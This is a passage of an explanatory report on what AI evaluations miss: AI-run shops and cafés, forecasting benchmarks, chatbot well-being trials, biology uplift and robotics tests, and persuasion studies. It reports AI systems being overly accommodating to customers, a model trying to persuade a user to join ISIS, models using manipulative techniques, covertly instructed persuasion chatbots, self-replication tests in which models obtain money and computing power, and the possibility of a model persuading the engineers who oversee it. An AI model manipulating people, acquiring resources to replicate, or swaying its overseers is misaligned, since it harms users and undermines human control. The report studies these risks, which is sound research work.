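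Andon Labs hoped in May that the café's losses mostly reflected startup costs, but the losses continued. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in. The early loss was therefore a good guide to the café's later results, as it had not been for the vending machines. Early results are also hard to interpret in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent real businesses and compete for profit. One of these businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, has made two sales and lost $503, which could be the start of a failure or an ordinary first month.

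Vending-Bench scores overstated how well models could run real vending machines in early 2025, but correctly indicated that models would soon run them at a profit. They are a much weaker guide to the shop and the café, which have to pay rent and wages and attract people from the street. The results of these real businesses also depend on their employees. One of Luna's staff, quoted by Slashdot, felt that it was "almost like I'm running the store", which suggests that the shop might do worse without capable employees. But Luna's losses don't establish that a person would have done better, because many new shops lose money and nobody gave a human manager the same lease and budget.

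### Forecasts and leaked answers

Nobody can shorten the delay in scoring a forecast, because the correct answer doesn't exist yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) asks models only about events that haven't happened. Some of its questions resolve after a week and others after ten years, so evaluators won't know until 2034 how well the models of 2024 answered the ten-year questions.

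A common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a type of event happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% will average 0.21, and an overconfident one who always says 90% will average 0.25. Luck makes individual scores vary so much that an evaluator needs about 84 independent questions before that gap reaches twice its standard error. Questions are often not independent, since one financial crisis can push the outcomes of dozens of economic questions in the same direction. An evaluator may have to spread the questions over years to get enough independent ones.

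*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) explains why evaluators often can't avoid the wait by asking a model to predict past events as if it didn't know the outcomes. Most simply, the model may have been trained on text about events after its official cutoff date. Search tools can also reveal outcomes. An evaluator can restrict a search to pages published before a certain day, but a site may have updated an old page since then, and search engines may rank a page highly because of what happened later.

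The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose an evaluator in 2026 collects questions that already have answers, and one of them asks whether a company will go bankrupt before 2040. If the company were still in business, the question would have no answer yet and wouldn't be in the set. A model can therefore answer yes without knowing anything about the company. Evaluators can avoid this by including only questions whose deadlines have passed, but that removes most questions about the distant future.

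That leaves accuracy over the next week or month as a substitute for accuracy over ten years, and it may be a poor one. A model that predicts next week will be like this week will usually do well on short-range questions, but the same approach could make its forecasts for the next decade badly wrong.

### Effects on people who keep using a chatbot

Effects that build up over time are hard to detect in a single conversation. If one conversation makes a person lonelier by 0.02 standard deviations, a trial with the usual statistical settings needs about 39,000 people in each group to detect it. If 28 daily conversations add up to 28 times that effect, 50 people per group are enough. Real effects may not add up this way, and may fade or reverse, but researchers can also find that out with a longer trial.

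In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues), a four-week trial with 981 people. The trial randomly assigned them to a text chatbot or one of two voice versions, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People with the voice versions seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, but these advantages shrank among heavy users. People who used any version more each day also tended to be lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people.

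This last result doesn't establish that heavy use caused the loneliness. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to it more. Every group in the trial also had a chatbot, so the trial can compare one version with another but can't show whether people would have been better off with none.

AISI has since run larger trials. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later reported following its advice, which rarely broke safety guidelines, according to an automatic grader. Two to three weeks later, the people who had discussed these topics were no better off than those who had chatted about hobbies. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent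 impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues adjusted how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users, in trials with 3,532 people. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health. A 2026 experiment on political persuasion lasted eight weeks, but people may use these products for years.

Trials like these are too slow and costly to repeat for every model, so evaluators also look for warning signs in the conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) argues that scoring single responses misses patterns, such as a chatbot repeatedly encouraging a user to depend on it or consistently supporting the user's own judgement. Some behaviour becomes worrying only when a chatbot repeats it, and some appears only after several turns. The paper cites an experiment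 in which 15 leading models performed about 39% worse on average when they received their instructions over several turns instead of all at once.

ImpactBench tests chatbots in six-turn conversations with a language model that plays a teenager or an adult. Another model judges, on 809 measures, whether the chatbot showed a helpful behaviour or avoided a harmful one. Across 48,540 conversations with ten chatbots, the chatbots showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful one in only 53.1%. In a sample of conversations, the judge's verdict matched the majority view of human experts 83.3% of the time, compared with about half expected by chance.

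Six-turn conversations are a better test than single replies, but they still take only minutes. ImpactBench can detect whether a chatbot encourages dependence, but not whether anyone becomes dependent. Its scores are good surrogates for long-term outcomes only if the behaviours it measures account for most of what happens to people over months of use. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that evaluators will ultimately have to relate such behaviour to measured outcomes in people. Doing so would require long trials.

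### Do results from older models carry over?

By the time a long trial ends, the model it tested is often out of date. If a one-year trial starts with a leading model that has a two-hour time horizon, and horizons keep growing at their recent pace, leading models will have horizons of about 20 hours when the trial ends. Experiments that run for years may also change models partway through. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December Luna was running on Claude Fable 5.2, a model that didn't exist when the shop opened in April. If the shop is profitable when its lease ends in 2029, nobody will be able to credit the result to any one model.

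An optimist could reply that people change much more slowly than models do, so if flattery from one chatbot makes people overconfident, flattery from its successor probably will too. Project Vend partly supports this. Claudius remained too accommodating to its customers through several changes of model, and Anthropic traces this to how it trains models to be helpful, which the old and new versions shared.

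But the losses in the first phase did not carry over to the second. The harm to the Turkish students also appeared with one version of the chatbot and was largely absent with the other, even though both used GPT-4 and differed mainly in their instructions. If changing the instructions can largely remove a delayed harm, changing the model could remove or introduce one. The surrogate index has the same weakness when evaluators apply it to a new model, because the older data come from people who used something else.

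Results from older models are more useful as warnings than as reassurance. If people became dependent on last year's chatbot, a developer has good reason to look for the same effect in this year's. Even if they didn't, they might become dependent on the new one, because it may be more enjoyable to talk to, remember more about its users and take up more of their day.

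## What goes unmeasured when tests stay on a computer?

A language model needs a person or a machine to change anything in the physical world. It can instruct someone who wants to do the job, such as a home cook following a recipe. It can control equipment, such as a robot arm or an automated laboratory. It can also pay or direct people to act for it, as Luna does with its shop staff. Evaluators test some of these routes more than others.

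| Route to a physical effect | What evaluators usually test | What usually stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing a person | Answers to written questions, and written procedures | Whether the person can carry out the advice |
| Controlling a machine | Simulated robots, and a few real ones | Long jobs with real equipment in unfamiliar places |
| Paying or directing people | Separate steps, such as passing an identity check | Whether people accept the job, do it well or report it |

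Hiring people gets the least attention. Some of AISI's self-replication tests cover parts of it, such as passing a financial firm's identity checks and buying computing power. Across 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power. But the tests are simplified, and a model that can pay for something may still be unable to find a reliable courier, explain the job and answer awkward questions. Luna's shop is a fuller test of hiring, but only for ordinary work with willing staff.

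### Why written biology tests can mislead

Much of the evidence on instruction comes from biology, because developers worry that a model could help a novice make a weapon. Written tests are the usual proxy for laboratory work, and models do very well on them. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). On AISI's biology troubleshooting questions, human experts score 44% and the best models score roughly 83%.

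AISI also asked non-experts to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. People who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have.

Whoever writes a test question has already noticed a problem, described it in technical terms and left out distracting details. In a laboratory, a novice may not see that anything is wrong, and so never asks. Much laboratory skill, such as judging the health of cells by eye or keeping a sample free of contamination, is tacit, which means that people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words. Novices also have to find the right materials, which a written question often names, and they may follow an answer that an expert would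 have recognized as wrong.

The gap between test answers and laboratory performance also appears when AI agents, rather than people, do the work. In AFMBench, agents design, run and analyse experiments with an atomic force microscope, which maps surfaces at a tiny scale. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that models' answers to questions about the subject did not reliably predict how well they worked in the laboratory.

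### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices at this kind of laboratory work. It is an uplift trial, which compares people with AI help to people without it.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, so the trial measured ability more closely than a trial of the public products would have.

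The participants received only safety training and four hours of instruction on how to use language models. They received a goal for each task and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, and they could try as often as they liked. The main measure was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

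AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

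The P-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Only the last row has a value below 0.05. That comparison is also the least reliable, because people who drop out of one group may differ from people who drop out of the other.

Other results also favored the AI group. It succeeded at the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members completed each of 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterward because so few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than their preregistered comparison.

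The trial was too small to show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the real rates were so low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from a completion rate of 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). Still, the results make a completion rate near 40% with AI unlikely. They also contradicted the forecasts of biology experts and experienced forecasters, who had expected 12% of people to succeed without AI and 27% with it.

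Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate of what leading models could do. GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks, and the trial included no later models. Hong and colleagues also expect better biology tools to make fewer errors and novices to get better at using AI. One of the people who ran the trial, writing for METR, adds that outside developers may need months to build useful tools on top of a new model.

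The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped. But participants who used the models more weren't more successful at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Since videos show people's hands at work, these ratings suggest that part of what the novices lacked was hard to convey in text.

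### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

A better chatbot might not help the novices much if they failed for lack of practice, but it could help a great deal if they failed because the chatbots misled them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to separate these explanations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) by reading participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. The analysis is a joint project of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute.

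In the DNA task, participants choose which fragments to join, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. The original trial counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong fragments. Their notebooks show that only 29 people used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Only 12 made the correct products, so the original count made the problem seem to lie in the lab work.

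Let $a$ be the share of the 60 people who took a workable plan into the laboratory, and $b$ the share of those who carried it out successfully. The overall success rate is $ab$, which is 20% on either count:

$$\frac{56}{60}\times\frac{12}{56} \approx 93\% \times 21\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{29}{60}\times\frac{12}{29} \approx 48\% \times 41\%$$

If a newer model gave all 60 people a workable plan and their success rate at the bench stayed the same, about 13 would succeed based on the original count, hardly more than the actual 12. The revised count gives about 25.

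The figure of 25 is probably too high, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, about half the group started that work with a plan that couldn't succeed, and better advice could fix that. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the older models did much worse on poorly worded questions. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. Lack of laboratory practice also mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

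### Tests closer to the bench

AISI has run its own hands-on studies and reports that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. It also reports that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, unlike in the trial by Hong and colleagues. But it gives no success rates and no comparison with unaided novices, so we can't tell how much the model contributed. Heavier users may also have been more persistent. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that compared novices who had an AI model with novices who had only the internet. With ten participants, the pilot could have detected only an enormous effect.

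More recent tests use realistic laboratory data but stay on a computer. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark in November 2026 in which agents interpret raw experimental data across 100 routine tasks. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. The agent sees what the scientists knew at the time and chooses the next experiment, and a marking scheme compares its choice with the laboratory's actual decision.

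GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. Some of their supposed errors could be reasonable alternatives, because a laboratory doesn't always make the best decision. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to do so.

According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

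### Machines that a model can control

An automated laboratory can do the physical work in some experiments. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that ChemAgents, an AI system for chemistry, physically carried out six multistep tasks and then a seventh in a new laboratory. People had prescribed the tasks. In other well-known projects, the AI system did no physical work. Co-Scientist, for example, proposed drugs and drug combinations for leukaemia, but human experts guided the work and chose which laboratory experiments came first.

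Simulations again make laboratory work look easier than it is. In *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), an agent wrote a correct procedure for laboratory equipment on the first attempt in 97% of 65 trials, but the task was to mix colours in a simulation. *LabVLA* (2026), which trained a robot model on simulated laboratory work, warns that real equipment drifts out of adjustment, chemicals vary and samples may become contaminated. It says there is a substantial gap between its results and a robot that could be trusted with a real experiment.

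Household robots face similar problems. In many current designs, a language model decides what to do next, and another model turns that decision and the camera images into movements. BEHAVIOR-1K, from Stanford University, tests both abilities on 1,000 everyday activities in simulated homes. The winner of its 2025 contest, Robot Learning Collective, fully completed the task in 12.4% of attempts. It scored 0.26 on the official measure, which gives credit for the fraction of a task's sub-goals that the robot achieves, according to Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard*. A robot that puts away nine plates out of ten could score 0.9 without completing the task. The winning system nearly solved some tasks and failed all ten attempts at others.

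Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge*, which closed to entries in October, doubled the contest to 100 tasks. Entrants could train on 1,950 hours of human demonstrations, up from about 1,200 the year before, so the 2025 scores may already understate what such robots can do.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a real wheeled robot, without arms so that the results would depend on planning instead of grip. The job was to bring someone butter, which involved finding the right package, noticing that the person had moved and waiting until they had taken the butter. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average of 40%, while people steering the same robot through a web page averaged 95%. No model noticed that the person had moved. Each model attempted each task only five times, so the differences between models mean little, but the gap between models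 and people is large.

A model driving a robot tried to warn the researchers about some stairs by moving closer to photograph them, but it controlled the robot poorly and drove it over the edge. On a written test, the model would have earned credit for recognising the danger, and its poor control of the robot would have gone unmeasured.

These models were from 2025, and robot results can become outdated quickly. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none a robotics expert, split into two teams to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

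Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same work to Claude Opus 4.7 in *Project Fetch*. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands, but gave no other help. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took less than ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had Claude and 361 for the team that didn't.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. People steering the robot by hand could fetch the ball after some practice, because they saw it go off course and adjusted their next movement. No human team had programmed the robot to fetch the ball either, although a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded. The tasks on which Opus 4.7 was so fast consist mostly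 of writing software, and none tested the hardest part of robotics, working out how to move each joint. Ilie and colleagues think that current models could probably fetch the ball with more time and better scaffolding.

In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, the first author of the time horizon study, wrote for METR and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes of human time. The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's usual software tasks was more than 100 times longer. Kwa gives the coffee figure in a single line and doesn't describe the method, so it's unclear whether the model controlled a robot or directed a person, and how many attempts it made.

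It is also nearly a year old. If the coffee horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as software horizons recently have, it would reach about 20 minutes within a year. If it doubled every 20 months, like the performance of Tesla's self-driving software, it would reach only about three minutes.

### Is physical skill a lasting barrier to harm?

All this could be reassuring, because even if a model explains a dangerous procedure perfectly, a novice may fail in the laboratory for lack of practice, and practice takes time. About 94% of participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues didn't complete the core tasks, even though the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into a single project.

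Other obstacles would remain even if AI made novices much better at laboratory work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They presumably think most people whom AI could help this way would still lack something else, such as the motive or the materials.

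In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak reply that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. The trial also partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher, and five completed all the core tasks. A trial of novices can't show how much AI would help trained biologists, who already have the skills the novices lacked. METR notes that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run.

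Someone without the skill, or an AI system acting by itself, may also be able to get it elsewhere. A hired technician could do the work today, but might ask questions, refuse or go to the police. An automated laboratory would reduce that risk, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that such a laboratory may be highly integrated and still able to do only a narrow range of physical tasks. The people who run it could also check what it was making. Robots that a model could command directly would avoid some of these problems, but a robot that completes an eighth of its simulated chores can't yet replace a technician.

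Physical skill is therefore a barrier for now, most of all for an AI system with no human helper and least for a group that already includes a trained biologist and needs only advice. Hands-on trials have mostly tested novices working alone, who fall between these extremes. The barrier will probably weaken as models give better advice and robots improve, although the evidence on robots doesn't show how quickly. A model that hires skilled people doesn't need better robots, and evaluators have tested that route least.

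## What goes unmeasured when no real person is persuaded?

A model that recruits helpers, sells something or talks an employee out of a safety rule has to persuade people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation gets around the person's judgement, for example by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a bias. A chatbot that points out the high fees on a user's savings account is using rational persuasion. If it invents a deadline to hurry the user into switching, it is manipulating them, even if the new account is better.

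An evaluator also has to decide what counts as success. The easiest measure is the opinion a person states right after a conversation, but people may say they agree out of politeness, or return to their old view within weeks. Evaluators can ask again months later to see whether the change lasted, and ask for something costly, such as a donation, to see whether people will act on their new view.

All of these measurements need real people. To avoid the cost and ethical problems, many evaluators use a model as the target of persuasion, have a model rate how persuasive a text is, or count how often a model tries to persuade, whether or not it succeeds.

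### How well do the proxies match real people?

In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tries to get another to donate money. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other model to say a particular word. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests assume a model responds to persuasion as a person would, a claim many researchers dispute.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) checked this assumption with old posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers matched successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same post, making 3,016 pairs. They then told eight models to play the person who wrote the post and decide whether each reply had changed their view.

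They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model and the person agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50%. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.178, so it agreed with the person about 59% of the time. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, agreed 54% of the time.

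The result also depends heavily on which model is the target. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 32%, so an evaluator could make the same persuader look more than twice as effective by switching targets. Using a panel of models wouldn't solve this, because the models agreed with one another much more than with people. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people responded better to new material.

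Predicting whether one stranger will change their mind after one reply is hard for anyone, so part of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of the task. Models do better when they only have to judge what people in general find persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model that compared arguments agreed with the majority of human judges 72% of the time, while two individual people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. A model judge can therefore help to rank arguments, but its rankings don't show how many people the better argument would persuade, if any.

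Counting a model's attempts to persuade avoids the need to predict anyone's reaction. In the test by Kowal and colleagues, a model is told to argue for 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to calls for violence. A simulated user disagrees, and another model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user to join ISIS. Attempts matter because an argument that fails with one person may work on another. But the test measures propensity, and a model that often tries to persuade may be bad at it.

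Akbulut and colleagues compared attempts at manipulation with their success in experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read information cards slanted towards one side. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it a hidden goal without telling it to use such techniques, and told it not to deceive anyone.

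In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's messages contained manipulative techniques when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions changed more opinions than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less opinion change, perhaps because the model used them when someone was already resisting. The techniques may still help sometimes, since the version told to use them was better at strengthening existing beliefs about investments.

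Success in one setting was also a poor predictor of success in another. The model had its clearest advantage over the cards on investments and its smallest on health, and participants in India responded differently from those in the other two countries on most measures. The model used manipulative techniques more often with simulated users than with real people, so even the count of attempts depended on whether the users were real.

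### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. People in the UK rated their agreement with one of ten policy statements on a scale from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, without being told which. They rated the statement again after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

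| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

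The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An evaluator who imposed those limits from the start, to make the contest fair, would have recorded a tie and missed the advantage the AI has in ordinary use. The AI might not win by as much in a spoken conversation, though, because it could not deliver 300 words in a second.

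Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did. The canvassers had to type, though, and a pound is a small sum to give up.

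Hackenburg and colleagues later contacted the participants again, which makes it possible to compare all the measures of success.

| Measure, compared with the control group | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion straight after the conversation | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Opinion five to ten months later | 1.9 points | No detectable effect |
| Donation straight after the conversation | 21 pence | 7 pence |
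| New donation about four and a half months later | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

About 85% of the AI's effect on opinion had disappeared by the follow-up. This loss hardly matters to a fraudster who needs one bank transfer, but it matters much more to a campaign that wants people to vote a certain way next year, unless the campaign can reach them again just before the election.

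Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Campaign advertisements are easier to beat than expert persuaders, and the study did not test whether people would have started such a conversation with a model without being paid.

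### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The voters used it for four weeks before the main experiment began.

For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of these people used a version of the chatbot with secret instructions to argue briefly against their position on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end, 632 of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

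| Result | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question opinion scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect on the opinion scale was only just statistically significant, and the one-point shift could easily be zero. The large effect of the open conversation agrees with what Hackenburg and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate receiving a persuasive message from accepting it. In simplified form:

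$$\text{average effect} = \text{share of people reached} \times \text{effect on each person reached}$$

When an experiment pays people to discuss a subject, nearly all of them encounter it, but in ordinary use it may never come up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers therefore added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never saw a mention.

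Lack of reach explains only part of the tenfold gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who met an argument against their position by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on each person reached:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation, so reach explains a factor of two in the gap and something else explains the remaining factor of five. One likely cause is that the covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The effect probably also faded over time. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the final survey, the effect on those reached was about 0.14, twice as large. This comparison is weaker evidence because it depends on what people chose to talk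 about.

A company could make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but users might notice. People found even the restrained version slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and didn't train it to persuade. But they also made persuasion easier than usual by paying people to hold at least ten conversations a week and choosing a subject on which few Americans have firm views.

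Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. That conclusion is fair for a company that secretly steers its users, but less so for a political campaign or a fraudster, who can start the conversation and whose total effect depends on how many people reply. On the opinion scale, one open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, so open persuasion would have the larger total effect if more than a tenth of the people contacted took part. Neither experiment measured that share.

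The limit on reach almost disappears when the target's job is to read what a model writes. An engineer who reviews a model's work, or a manager who decides whether to give it more access, will discuss the relevant subject every day. For these people, the results with paid participants may be the better guide, although an engineer who expects the model to argue its case might be harder to convince than a member of the public.

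### What researchers may not test

Because causing real harm in an experiment isn't defensible, Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities, investment funds and food supplements that participants discussed, and explained the deception afterwards in a video and a compulsory quiz.

The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. An ethical experiment has to stop before that point, so evaluators must infer significant harm from a small one, such as a participant giving up part of a $3 bonus.

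Consent also limits whom researchers can study. People with dementia or in a mental health crisis may be easy targets for fraud and unable to give informed consent. Participants are usually adults who signed up for paid surveys. The AI's advantage over human persuaders held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. This is good evidence that age or politics makes little difference to whether the AI or the human is more persuasive, but the study provides no data on people who could not have joined it.

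Asking for consent can also put people on their guard. The voters who used the covert chatbot knew they might encounter persuasive information, but didn't know the subject or the method of persuasion.

Researchers can study some AI persuasion during real elections. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots shifted participants' ratings of candidates by about ten points on average. Those participants had agreed to take part. Secretly canvassing thousands of voters who hadn't agreed could change who wins, and telling them afterwards wouldn't undo the result.

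Researchers at the University of Zurich failed to get consent from the people they tried to persuade. For several months in 2024 and 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than a thousand comments on ChangeMyView without telling its users or moderators, although the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. Comments from some accounts were written as if by a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

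The researchers defended the experiment by citing the subject's importance. Their argument has some force, because other experiments lack participants who are arguing for their own reasons and don't know they are being tested. Early results suggested that the AI comments changed minds several times as often as human ones. But users had come to debate other people and had no chance to refuse to take part. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the team decided not to publish, so the deception produced little evidence that others can use or check. Kowal and colleagues note that the study caused severe ethical concern even though it avoided dangerous subjects such as extremism.

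There were better ways to use the same forum. Chen, Chen and Li studied old posts and contacted nobody. OpenAI has had people rate, off the forum, how persuasive replies to ChangeMyView posts are. Neither method can measure how unsuspecting people respond to AI. Velez and colleagues came closer in an experiment that asked for general consent first and kept the details secret until later.

Safety concerns also limit what researchers can share. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations but withheld the rest, partly because AISI's rules don't allow it to release transcripts. Records of which arguments changed people's minds could help someone train a more persuasive model.

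### Why safety frameworks disagree about persuasion

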